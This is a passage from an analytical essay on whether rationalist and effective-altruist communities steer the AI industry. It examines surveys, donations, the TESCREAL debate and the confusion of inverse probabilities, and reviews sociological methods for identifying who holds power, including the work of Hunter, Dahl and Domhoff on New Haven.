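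The survey is too small to settle much. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part. The industry group had fewer than 20 people and the safety group no more than about 10, most of whom came from a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Field also found that 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts, which Field takes as a reason to teach them more clearly. But people who already find the subject alarming are more likely to read about it, so knowledge may be a result of worry as well as a cause.

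"Industry" in that survey could mean any company that employs machine learning engineers, so its results may not apply to the leading AI companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from those companies and from universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. On this question, the company researchers were closer to a view that Yudkowsky and Bostrom have defended for years. They may have learned it from the AI-risk communities, or they may have formed it by watching AI take over more of their own work.

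People who worry about AI may also doubt that those working on the problem will succeed. In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does safety research, surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a larger group of effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers doubted that their field was on track to succeed in time. The survey predates the most capable current models, so it is weaker evidence of what the community thinks now.

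### Pausing and regulating AI

People who agree about the danger often disagree about what to do. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools the world would need to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause."

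*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the day the statement appeared, when it had 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories include a recruiter and an account executive as well as many safety researchers, so concern about the speed of progress has spread beyond those who work on safety. But 191 people are a tiny part of Google's workforce, and employees who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that by September people inside OpenAI were debating how far and how fast the race could safely go.

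Many people in the AI-risk communities would go further than the statement. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful models. Other members work at the leading AI companies, often because they think somebody careful should be among those developing the most advanced AI. Members therefore disagree with one another about pausing roughly as much as the communities disagree with the companies.

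Donations are a rough guide to opinions on regulation. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, draws on federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $50 million to two networks of political committees, one backing AI-friendly candidates and the other backing Trump. The first network opposed Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had championed a New York law on AI safety. Yet 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and three others gave $405,000 in total to committees supporting him. Anthropic's employees gave to the same side as their chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave $1 million to Public First, a committee that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, and five employees gave it $2.2 million between them.

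Some of these donors probably have ties to the communities. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* suggests that effective altruism partly explains the size and number of the gifts, and notes that many of OpenAI's largest donors appear to work on safety. The OpenAI donations are better evidence of conviction than the Anthropic ones, because the OpenAI employees were opposing their own company's president. Both groups are very small, and a few dozen donors are weak evidence of what the thousands of colleagues who gave nothing believe.

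There is even less evidence about the wider technology sector. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people in the technology industry and others who claimed experience with AI supported regulation. They were also more open to a role for technology companies than people who scored well on the poll's test of AI knowledge. This group seems friendlier to regulation than the founders surveyed in 2017, but the poll included employees as well as founders, and the two surveys asked about different kinds of regulation.

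### Sharing a belief without joining a community

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed it, as did hundreds of others, including Bill Gates and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

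Sharing the communities' belief about AI risk is too broad a test of membership. It would make the heads of three leading AI companies members, which would settle the question of who steers the industry, but it would also include Gates and hundreds of professors who have never been to a meetup. Altman would easily qualify, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But he has also described effective altruism as an "incredibly flawed movement", according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, and someone who says that is not a member under most of the criteria in the first section.

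Some critics suspect that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful or to invite rules that would burden smaller rivals. This may explain some of their public statements, but not Altman's remark about superintelligence, which he made in a blog post in early 2015, several months before OpenAI existed. The same post recommends a book by Bostrom, so Altman had taken an idea from these communities without joining them.

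We also can't tell what somebody will do from their belief that AI could cause human extinction. Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that July he announced a new AI company, xAI. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is a reason to stop, while Altman and Amodei run companies that build the technology. All four could give the same answers to a survey that covered only extinction.

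### The TESCREAL thesis

Some critics think the shared outlook is deeper than opinions about taxes or pauses. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, the philosopher who called Anthropic "basically an EA organization", make this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym combines seven movements or sets of ideas:

- transhumanism, which aims to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology
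- extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines smarter than people will soon transform the world
- cosmism, in its modern form a hope that humans and their digital descendants will spread through space
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time.

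Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share a history, many followers and a vision of utopia. In that utopia, our descendants live vastly better lives and settle the galaxy with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Gebru and Torres trace this vision to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. They believe it drives the race to build AGI and leads its supporters to neglect people whom AI already harms.

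Their strongest evidence is about a few people who knew one another. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all wrote on the Extropians' mailing list, years before LessWrong or effective altruism existed. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute helped run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. At the 2010 summit, two of DeepMind's founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, approached the investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, and he became one of DeepMind's first major backers. Legg had earlier suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Ben Goertzel, a researcher who later wrote a cosmist manifesto. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

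This is good evidence that transhumanist circles helped the first AGI companies get started, but weaker evidence that their ideology drives the industry today. The researchers who founded the field of AI in the 1950s already hoped to build machines that could do whatever people do. And a company with no transhumanist beliefs might still want to sell software that replaces expensive workers.

The link to eugenics is even weaker. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. But a movement's origins do not determine what its members believe, and most modern transhumanists say they want people to choose enhancements freely. Gebru and Torres point to a continuing preoccupation with intelligence. LessWrong still asks for IQ scores in its survey, though only 137 of the 558 respondents gave one in 2023.

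In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), Ozy Brennan objects that people hold some of these views without the rest. An effective altruist can fund malaria nets for twenty years without wanting to live forever or settle another planet. The surveys in the previous section support this objection, because they show that the communities overlap only partly. Nobody seems to have asked one group of people about all seven views, so the number who hold all seven is unknown.

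Torres answers this kind of objection by saying that the thesis describes movements rather than every person in them. Historians can say useful things about Christianity even though Christians disagree about a great deal. On this reading, the thesis requires only shared origins, overlapping leaders and a vision that the most influential people hold.

With this answer, the thesis can still be defended as history, but it can show less about the technology sector. If the bundle describes a small circle of founders, donors and writers, researchers cannot infer that circle's beliefs from a survey of LessWrong readers, or the readers' beliefs from the circle's. They then have to check each founder's views individually.

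### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the hardest case for the thesis because it shares much of the AI-risk communities' vision but fights them over it. The movement began online in 2022, and its name is a jab at effective altruism. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos. Verdon and other accelerationists argue that life and intelligence grow by capturing ever more energy, that free markets speed this up, and that people should help it along. They expect extremely capable AI and hope that civilisation will spread to the stars. Some are relaxed about machines eventually replacing humans.

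Bostrom would recognise most of these expectations; the disagreement is about caution. Accelerationists think advanced AI will probably go well if nobody controls it, and that the greater danger is a government or a few companies using fear to seize control. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen names Beff Jezos among its "patron saints" and lists "existential risk" among the ideas it calls the enemy. He argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

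In the manifesto, Andreessen is as hostile to regulation as founders typically were in 2017, but he rejects a universal basic income, whereas most of them wanted more redistribution. It is unknown how many people in the technology sector agree with him, because the available surveys do not cover effective accelerationism.

Torres treats the argument between accelerationists and effective altruists as a family dispute, because both sides want the same future and disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to get there. That description is fair if the question is whether anyone should want that future. It is much less helpful for working out who steers the AI industry, where people disagree about how fast to build, what to regulate and whether to stop. Yudkowsky and Andreessen give opposite answers to all three questions, so knowing that someone belongs to the bundle does not tell us which side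 they are on.

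## Why does overrepresentation not show control?

The communities and the technology sector share many people and some opinions, so they are easy to mistake for one group. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller nearly did so in a talk at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people registered and attended, including many Trump administration staff. In the talk, which he published on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), Miller called for a worldwide end to the development of superintelligence. He said it could exterminate humanity and would otherwise ruin education, work, marriage and religion.

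In the part on religion, Miller described most American AI developers as liberal atheists from the Bay Area who put their faith in a coming superintelligence instead of God. He called this faith the "common denominator" among millions of technology workers, AI developers, venture capitalists, rationalists and effective accelerationists.

Several LessWrong readers objected to Miller's talk. Kaj Sotala had expected to applaud an attempt to interest conservatives in AI safety, but thought the talk demonised much of the AI safety community and would lead listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Another reader pointed out that many rationalists, including Yudkowsky, oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, and asked why Miller had antagonised likely allies.

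Miller, who had taken part in LessWrong and effective altruism for years, replied that "common denominator" implied overlap, not total agreement. He wrote that the groups overlapped socially, financially, ethically and geographically. He added that many rationalists had fought for AI safety, but many others had gone to work for AI companies.

The surveys show social overlap, but that supports a much weaker claim than the one Miller made in the talk. He said the groups' common denominator was faith in a machine god, which would mean that all of them share it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the groups about that. The groups are also very unequal in size. Rationalists probably number in the thousands, so nearly all of the "millions" Miller mentioned must be other people.

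Miller also told Sotala that much of the rationalist and EA community was naive and "being played by bad actors in the AI industry", which is a version of the claim that the industry steers the communities.

In an exchange with Miller, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, drew a more useful distinction between people "associated with" building superintelligence and those "responsible" for it. Miller wanted people to stigmatise anyone associated with it, but largely agreed with Habryka that the stigma should be reserved for those responsible. A survey of members can show how many are associated with the industry, but not how many are responsible for what it does.

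### Three shares that are easy to confuse

Arguments about overlap often mix up three quantities:

- the share of community members who work in technology
- the share of technology workers who are community members
- the share of the people controlling the leading AI companies who are community members.

The LessWrong surveys give a rough estimate of the share of members in computing, the nearest available figure to the share who work in technology. They did not sample technology workers or the people who control companies, so they do not show how common rationalists are in either group. Readers can easily mistake a high share of rationalists in computing for evidence that many people in computing are rationalists.

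This mistake is called the confusion of the inverse, or inverse fallacy, and experts make it too. Krämer and Gigerenzer collected examples from medicine, courtrooms and newspapers in *How to Confuse with Statistics* (2005). In one, researchers told experienced German doctors that about 0.3% of people have bowel cancer, that a screening test detects half of those cases, and that it wrongly gives a positive result for 3% of healthy people. They then asked the doctors how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the cancer.

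About half the doctors answered 50% or 47%, but the correct answer is about 5%. Among 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer and 15 of them test positive. Of the 9,970 who don't have it, about 299 also test positive, so only 15 of the 314 positive results are correct. The doctors had mostly confused the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick.

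Psychologists have noticed the same habit in their own profession. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* cites a 1955 complaint that clinicians mistook how often patients with a diagnosis show a sign for the chance that someone with the sign has the diagnosis. In a small experiment with 45 people, *The inverse fallacy* (Villejoubert and Mandel, 2002) found that the inverse probabilities predicted the errors in people's probability estimates.

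The mistake is much easier to avoid with counts than with percentages. When researchers gave 48 doctors a similar problem about breast cancer, very few of those who saw percentages got it right, while most of those who saw counts were right or close.

### A worked example

Suppose the communities have 20,000 members, all with jobs, in a country with 160 million workers, of whom 5 million work in computing. Suppose also that 56.5% of the members are in computing, as in the 2023 LessWrong survey.

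| | In computing | In other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 11,300 | 8,700 | 20,000 |
| Non-members | 4,988,700 | 154,991,300 | 159,980,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 155,000,000 | 160,000,000 |

More than half of the members are in computing, but only 0.23% of computing workers are members (11,300 out of 5 million). A company with 440 programmers would have about one member on average, and many companies of that size would have none.

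The overrepresentation ratio is the same whether it is calculated from computing workers' share of the community or from community members' share of computing workers. Computing workers make up 56.5% of the community and 3.125% of the workforce, a ratio of about 18. Community members make up 0.226% of computing workers and 0.0125% of the workforce, also a ratio of about 18.

This is not a coincidence. If membership had nothing to do with occupation, 3.125% of the 20,000 members, or 625 people, would work in computing. The true number is 11,300, about 18 times as many. Both ratios compare the actual overlap with the overlap that chance would produce, so it makes no difference which group comes first:

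ratio = (people in both groups × all workers) ÷ (members × computing workers)

The ratio also doesn't depend on the community's size. If the community had only 200 members and 113 worked in computing, the ratio would still be about 18, even though the community would be too small for most programmers to have met a member. If it had 2 million members, with the same 56.5% in computing, members would make up 22.6% of all computing workers and the ratio would still be about 18.

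American employment figures are close enough to the invented ones. Computing's share of jobs was still 3.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). Another Bureau series, which also covers self-employed people, shows 6.7 million workers in these occupations out of 163.5 million in 2025, or 4.1%. These shares would give ratios of about 17 and 14, respectively. The number of members is much less certain.

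Members could still make up a sizeable share of the staff at the leading AI companies, even though they are a tiny share of computing workers. If a hypothetical 1,000 of the 20,000 worked at the four companies in Olson's count, which together had just over 11,000 employees, they would be about 9% of the staff.

### Why the surveys cannot count controllers

Now suppose that 200 people control the leading AI companies. (A later section covers the actual people.) The table compares a world in which none of the 200 belong to the community with one in which 40 do. The community has 20,000 members in both worlds, so in the second, 40 of the 200 take the place of 40 other members.

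| | No controllers are members | 40 controllers are members |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members in computing | 56.5% | 56.3% to 56.7% |
| Share of computing workers who are members | 0.226% | 0.225% to 0.227% |
| Share of controllers who are members | 0% | 20% |

The ranges depend on how many of the 40 work in computing, but even at the extremes, the share of members in computing changes by only 0.2 percentage points. In a random sample the size of the 2023 LessWrong survey, chance could easily shift that share by four points in either direction.

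A random sample of 558 members would include about one of the 40 controllers on average, and about a third of samples would include none. A controller who responded would be hard to recognise, since the published results do not report board seats or voting shares. Even if all 200 controllers were members, they would make up 1% of the community.

The surveys therefore cannot rule out control. Applying the 0.23% membership rate among computing workers to the 200 controllers gives fewer than one member, but this estimate assumes that controllers resemble a random selection of computing workers. Some are investors who have never worked in computing, and others may have founded an AI company after years of reading about superintelligence. Expecting 56.5% of the controllers, or 113, to be members would be the confusion of the inverse, because 56.5% is the share of members who work in computing.

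The ratio is still some evidence of membership. We would expect 0.025 members among 200 random workers and 0.45 among 200 random computing workers, which is 18 times as many but less than one. So knowing that someone works in computing is a reason to think it more likely that they are a member, but it's a very poor substitute for finding out whether they are.

Even an accurate count of members among the controllers would not show whether the members had control. If the 200 controllers were divided equally among five companies, the 40 members could be a fifth of the controllers at each company and lose every vote, or they could be all the controllers of a single company.

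### Common causes

Two groups can overlap heavily without affecting each other, for example because both draw many members from the same place. Computing accounts for 13.2% of jobs in and around San Jose, compared with 3.4% nationally, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in San Jose-Sunnyvale-Santa Clara*. If a hiking club recruited half its members there and half across the rest of the country, whatever their jobs, about 8.3% of its members would work in computing, so its overrepresentation ratio would be about 2.4. That ratio would result from where the club recruits, and would not show that the club steers the software industry or that software companies control the club.

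Location alone cannot produce a ratio as high as 17, because the ratio would be about 3.9 even if every member of the hiking club lived near San Jose. Age, sex, education and an interest in mathematics could each also add to the overlap, and an earlier section gives some evidence that an interest in mathematics does.

The ratio also can't show who is recruiting whom. AI companies might hire people they find through LessWrong, people at AI companies might discover LessWrong at work, or a mathematics degree might lead people to both. Each of these could produce the same table of counts.

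Even if researchers knew whether each person joined the community or entered the industry first, that would only show how people arrived, not how much control they had once there. If LessWrong led thousands of philosophy students to become programmers, it would have greatly influenced their careers, but they might all still be carrying out their managers' decisions.

### Leaders, familiar faces and loose definitions

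Another common error is to assume that a group's leaders resemble its members. A group's average can be misleading about part of the group, as an invented example from Krämer and Gigerenzer shows. A firm hires 158 of 1,000 applicants (15.8%), but only 38 of the 400 who are not white. Of those 38, 36 are Hispanic. The firm hires 18% of Hispanic applicants, which is above its overall rate, but only two of the 200 Black applicants.

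The leaders of a community or an industry are usually a small part of it, so averages for the whole group are a poor guide to what its leaders are like. Software engineers are common in effective altruism, but as an earlier section showed, that is a poor guide to who runs it.

People also make this error when they judge technology workers in general by a few of them. Miller said that people in these groups speak of summoning a "sand-god", since chips are made from sand. Some of them may well talk like this, but that is little evidence of the religious views of other programmers, such as those who maintain payroll software.

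People also tend to mistake a group's most distinctive members for its typical ones. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a model in which people think first of the types that are more common in a group than in a comparison group. For example, many people think of Floridians as elderly because old people are somewhat more common in Florida than elsewhere, although only about 17% of Floridians are elderly. In the paper's experiments, changing the comparison group changed people's beliefs about a group that had stayed the same.

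The measure in this model is like the overrepresentation ratio, except that it compares a group with everyone outside it instead of with everyone. In the worked example, members are about 40 times as common among computing workers as among other workers. If Bordalo and colleagues are right, rationalists should come to mind easily when people think about programmers, even though fewer than 1% of programmers are rationalists.

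News coverage probably makes this worse. Newspapers may report on a rationalist who starts an AI company or resigns from one in protest, but not on one who maintains a university's computers. Readers who know the communities only from the news may overestimate how many members have important jobs in AI.

The remaining error is to define membership too loosely. Counting everyone who fears human extinction from AI would include the heads of several leading AI companies, but the 56.5% occupational figure describes only people who answered a LessWrong survey. An argument for control that cites both those executives and the 56.5% combines facts about two different groups.

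The definition of technology can cause the same problem. If a writer moves from "computing" to "tech" to "the AI industry", each step may seem harmless, but the AI industry is a small fraction of computing.

### What overrepresentation does support

The high ratio does suggest that members and computing workers meet more often than chance would predict. In the worked example, a person who knows 200 randomly chosen computing workers has about a 36% chance of knowing at least one member, compared with about 2.5% for someone who knows 200 randomly chosen workers from the whole economy. Real acquaintances cluster by city, employer and friendship, so some programmers know dozens of members and probably most know none.

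A member who knows 50 other members would know about 28 people in computing through the community alone, while a typical programmer might never meet a member. If opinions spread mainly through ordinary acquaintance, members would hear far more from people in the technology sector than those people would hear from members. That slightly favours the view that the industry influences the communities. But one acquaintance who runs an AI company could matter more than thousands who do not, and the ratio does not show who has such acquaintances.

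Overlap also makes hiring easier. Companies can find many engineers in these communities who have already thought about the dangers of AI, and members can learn about jobs from people they trust. Roughly one in eight respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey had found a job or an employee through the community. This can help a company as much as a community, since a manager who hires from LessWrong gains skilled staff and can still dismiss them.

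A shared vocabulary is another likely result. People who read the same websites and work in the same offices learn to use terms such as "alignment" and "p(doom)" without explaining them. This makes it easier for a safety researcher to persuade an engineer, but it doesn't commit them to the same conclusions. Miller used "p(doom)" in his talk, putting his own figure at well over 50%, and then asked his audience to destroy the AI industry's influence in Washington.

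## How can one tell who holds power over an industry?

Membership surveys cannot identify the people who control an industry, so other evidence is needed. American sociologists and political scientists debated a similar problem in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly in studies of cities. Some asked informed people who had power, some listed the people in powerful offices, and others traced who got their way in decisions. These methods sometimes led to opposite conclusions about the same place.

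### Asking who has power

The sociologist Floyd Hunter introduced the reputational method in *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of Atlanta. He asked knowledgeable people to name the city's most powerful figures, interviewed those they named, and concluded that a small group of business leaders dominated the city.

*Methods of Elite Identification* (Hoffmann-Lange 2018) describes how Hunter then tried the method on the whole country. He asked national associations to name five top leaders each, leaving out government officials. He narrowed the nearly 500 names down through interviews between 1953 and 1958. Informants consistently chose between 100 and 200 men, and most of those at the top knew one another. But Hunter allowed politicians in the later rounds, and 52 of his final 100 leaders were politicians or political appointees. He did not clearly explain how he combined the rounds.

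The reputational method measures what people believe about power. Informants may know their own field well but repeat newspaper accounts of everything else. Lightcone's statement that LessWrong heavily influenced the leaders of at least four big AI developers is reputational evidence from an informant with a reason to believe it.

Still, reputations have some value as evidence. The sociologist G. William Domhoff defends the method in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* (2007). In two studies that compared American cities with foreign ones, informants in the foreign cities named business leaders less often, so informants were not just repeating a belief that business always rules. The political scientist Clarence Stone later traced decisions in Atlanta and, in Domhoff's view, largely confirmed Hunter's findings.

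### Listing who holds the offices

In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the executive branch and the military made the big national decisions in the United States. He showed that corporate leaders held far more than their share of top government posts. He was measuring a group's share of the important offices, which the number of programmers among rationalists does not show.

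Researchers who use the positional method choose the sectors that matter, then the main organisations in each, then the top posts, and find out who holds them. Others can repeat and check the work. A German study in 1995 identified 3,941 people in such posts across 14 sectors and interviewed 2,341 of them.

However, the method tends to treat all the chosen posts as equally powerful. Some people never use the powers of their office, or use them as someone else wants. Hoffmann-Lange adds that a list of offices leaves out people whose influence comes from their knowledge, contacts or bargaining skill. For example, it would omit an adviser whom every chief executive consults.

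### Dahl's test

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that neither Hunter nor Mills had shown that anyone ruled. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he complained that people could protect such claims from any evidence. If a city's visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that a hidden group stands behind them. If that group turns out not to rule either, the believer can always propose another one behind it.

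Dahl proposed three conditions for testing the claim:

1. The alleged elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of important decisions in which the group wanted something different from any other likely group.
3. In those decisions, the group regularly got its way.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If everybody wanted the same outcome, the outcome cannot show who decided it. Dahl also warned against confusing a group that could control events if it acted together with one that does act together. The AI-risk communities disagree about whether to pause AI development, so members who held most of a company's board seats might still vote against one another.

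### Who ruled New Haven?

Dahl tried out his approach in New Haven, a Connecticut city of about 160,000 people. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he first asked whether the city's social and business elites were the same people. He counted 231 "social notables", who had attended a debutante ball in one of three years, and 238 "economic notables", who included bank directors, large property owners and the heads of large companies. Only 24 people were in both groups. That was dozens of times as many as chance would produce, but far too few for Dahl to treat the two elites as one.

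Dahl then examined decisions about urban renewal, public schools and the parties' nominations for office, and counted the people who had successfully started or blocked a policy. Of the 50 top leaders, 27 had influenced a single decision, 20 had influenced several in the same area, and only three had been successful in more than one area. Just 11 of the 50 were notables of either kind. None of the 50 prominent citizens Dahl and his assistants interviewed hinted that a secret group ran the city. Dahl concluded that wealth, social standing and popularity with voters belonged to different people, and that no group had enough of everything to rule.

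The notables were most active in urban renewal, a programme that used federal money to clear and rebuild poor neighbourhoods. They took part 27 times as often as expected by chance, a higher ratio than any estimate for computing workers among rationalists. But they made up only 10% of the participants, and many of them sat on a committee that Dahl thought merely approved what the mayor, Richard Lee, had already decided.

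### What Domhoff's reanalysis changed

Dahl later lent his interview transcripts to Domhoff, who combined them with archives and new interviews. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff objects that a guest list is a poor measure of the upper class, partly because almost a third of the guests in 1958 and 1959 worked for Yale. He uses membership in three social clubs instead.

| Business leaders | Sign of social standing | Share who had it |
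|---|---|---|
| Dahl's 238 economic notables | Attended the ball | 10% |
| The same 238 people | Belonged to at least one of the clubs | 43% |
| 319 local directors and law partners in Domhoff's business network | Belonged to at least one of the clubs | 56% |
| 91 local people in that network with seats on two or more boards | Belonged to at least one of the clubs | 80% |

Domhoff raised the share of Dahl's economic notables who counted as social elite from 10% to 43% by defining that elite differently. The number of AI executives who count as community members depends just as much on how membership is defined.

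Domhoff also argues that Dahl chose the wrong decisions. Most notables lived in the suburbs, so they could not hold party office in New Haven. The suburbs also had better schools, which gave them little reason to fight over the school decisions in Dahl's sample, one of which was about eye tests. They cared instead about spending, and businesspeople dominated the board that controlled the school budget.

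In urban renewal, the archives contradict Dahl's picture of reluctant business leaders. Planners had proposed clearing the Oak Street neighbourhood by 1944, ten years before Lee took office. A few days after Lee's election in November 1953, leaders of the Chamber of Commerce arranged a lunch to explain the whole programme to him and urge him to act. The city needed a private buyer for the cleared land before it could apply for federal help, and Yale offered to buy it. When Lee's aides brought the city's largest bank a modest plan for rebuilding the main downtown street, its leaders said they would support only something bigger. The project grew, and the bank got permission to buy land there when others could only lease it.

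Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale ruled New Haven, while Mayor Lee and his aides governed it. The documents show that Dahl underestimated the business leaders, but they are weaker evidence that these leaders could have overruled the mayor. Lee, who had worked for both the Chamber and Yale, said at the lunch that he entirely agreed with the programme, so this episode does not meet Dahl's second condition. The bank's demand for a bigger project is better evidence, because the bank could have withheld something the city needed.

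Yale didn't always win. It lost the housing site at Oak Street to a local developer and his partners, who complained to federal officials that the bidding was rigged. Domhoff treats this as a quarrel within the city's power structure, because the developer belonged to the same coalition of people who profited from growth. That may be fair, but a coalition defined broadly enough to include both sides can never lose. Counting every dispute between AI executives as a victory for "Silicon Valley" would create the same problem.

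The case also shows how long it can take to learn who made a decision. Dahl's main informants were Lee and his chief aide, Edward Logue, who had strong reason to take the credit. Researchers did not see some of the letters showing other people's part in the programme until the 1990s. Accounts of recent decisions at AI companies also depend on interviews with ambitious people.

### Decisions that never happen

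Tracing decisions cannot reveal power that keeps an issue from being raised. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, call the use of such power "nondecision-making", in which people use the community's values, institutions and procedures to limit debate to safe issues. Suppose Nadia thinks a model needs six more months of testing but says nothing because her managers have rejected every long delay. A researcher who looked for disputes would find none, even though the managers' power had kept her from raising the issue.

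A record of success can be just as misleading. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president can win nearly every vote by sending Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, so the wins do not show power over Congress. Similarly, a safety team whose recommendations the company always accepts may have learned not to make the ones the company would reject.

Under one definition, a person exercises power over another only when the two are in conflict and the other gives way for fear of losing something important. If a sentry points a gun at a soldier and orders him to halt, and the soldier stops because he believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has not exercised power. Similarly, a safety team has not exercised power over a company that delays a model because its executives already wanted to delay it.

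Comparing similar places can sometimes show that one of them put off or avoided a decision. In 1971 the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two polluted cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large employers, passed an air pollution law in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had delayed the issue in Gary, even though the company did little openly.

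The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that one person can have power over another by shaping what the other wants, so that no conflict occurs. This would explain why people accept arrangements that harm them, but it is very hard to test. A researcher has to know what people would have wanted without the influence, and may be tempted to assume they would have shared the researcher's own views.

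Dahl had noticed that leaders shape preferences too. In *Who Governs?*, he suggested that this is easier when leaders agree with one another and harder when rivals give people other sources of information. An engineer who stops worrying about AI after joining an AI company may have learned something or absorbed the opinions of people who control promotions. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the engineer believed beforehand and how the beliefs of similar people outside the company changed over the same years.

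### What shared directors prove

Researchers often map who sits on more than one board. These shared directorships, or interlocks, are easy to find in public records. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven: More Details*, Domhoff counted 416 people in the city's business network, of whom 96 sat on at least two boards. The 25 directors of the largest bank connected it to 28 other organisations. Domhoff thought these links made the bank's power worth investigating but did not settle the question.

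Mizruchi (1996) explains in *What Do Interlocks Do?*, a review of the research, that the same tie can have several causes. A manufacturer might invite a banker onto its board to make borrowing easier. The bank might want someone on the board to watch over a loan. Or the banker might enjoy the prestige, or be an old friend of the chairman. Only the bank's wish to watch over its loan suggests that it has power over the manufacturer, and even then the banker has one vote among many.

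There is better evidence that interlocks spread information. In 1991 the sociologist Gerald Davis found that companies were more likely to adopt a defence against hostile takeovers if they shared directors with companies that already had it. But *Networks of corporate power revisited* (2011) reports that researchers who mapped interlocks had trouble answering what Mizruchi called the "So what?" question, because the maps rarely showed what the ties changed.

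American law generally forbids competitors from sharing directors, so rival AI companies are unlikely to do so. *Interlocking Directorates in the Corporate Community*, on the website Who Rules America?, traces 13 people who linked Citigroup to 25 other corporations, none of them a bank. An AI company will mostly share directors with investors, suppliers and nonprofits. If one of its directors also runs a foundation with roots in effective altruism, ideas can easily pass between the two organisations, but the tie does not show which of them, if either, gets its way.

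### Five questions for an alleged controller

Each method covers something that the others miss. Together they suggest five questions to ask about any person or group said to control an AI company:

1. Can they appoint or dismiss the chief executive?
2. Can they grant or withhold capital and computing power?
3. Can they stop a release?
4. Did they prevail when others opposed them?
5. Would the decision have been different without them?

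Company charters, shareholder agreements and stock market filings usually show who can appoint directors and whether those directors can dismiss the chief executive. An investor who appoints two of nine directors needs the support of other directors to dismiss anyone. Even a clear right to dismiss may be unusable. Bachrach and Baratz note that a threat works only if the person threatened believes it. A board may not dare to dismiss a chief executive whose staff would leave too, and the chief executive will know that.

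One can judge how much power investors and suppliers of computing power hold over a company from its funding agreements and supply contracts, and from how quickly it could replace them. Money that a company expects next month gives an investor more leverage than money it has already received. Investors and suppliers can also depend on the company. For example, a supplier that has built data centres for one customer may be unable to afford to cut that customer off.

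A company's safety rules may name the people who must approve a release, and a government may have legal power to block one. Their power depends on whether anyone can overrule them or rewrite the rules. An unused veto is hard to interpret, because staff may have held back every model they expected its holder to reject, or the holder may have been afraid to use it. Power can also be narrow. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a traffic policeman, who may have power over people only as motorists. Similarly, someone who can delay a dangerous model may have no say in what the company builds next.

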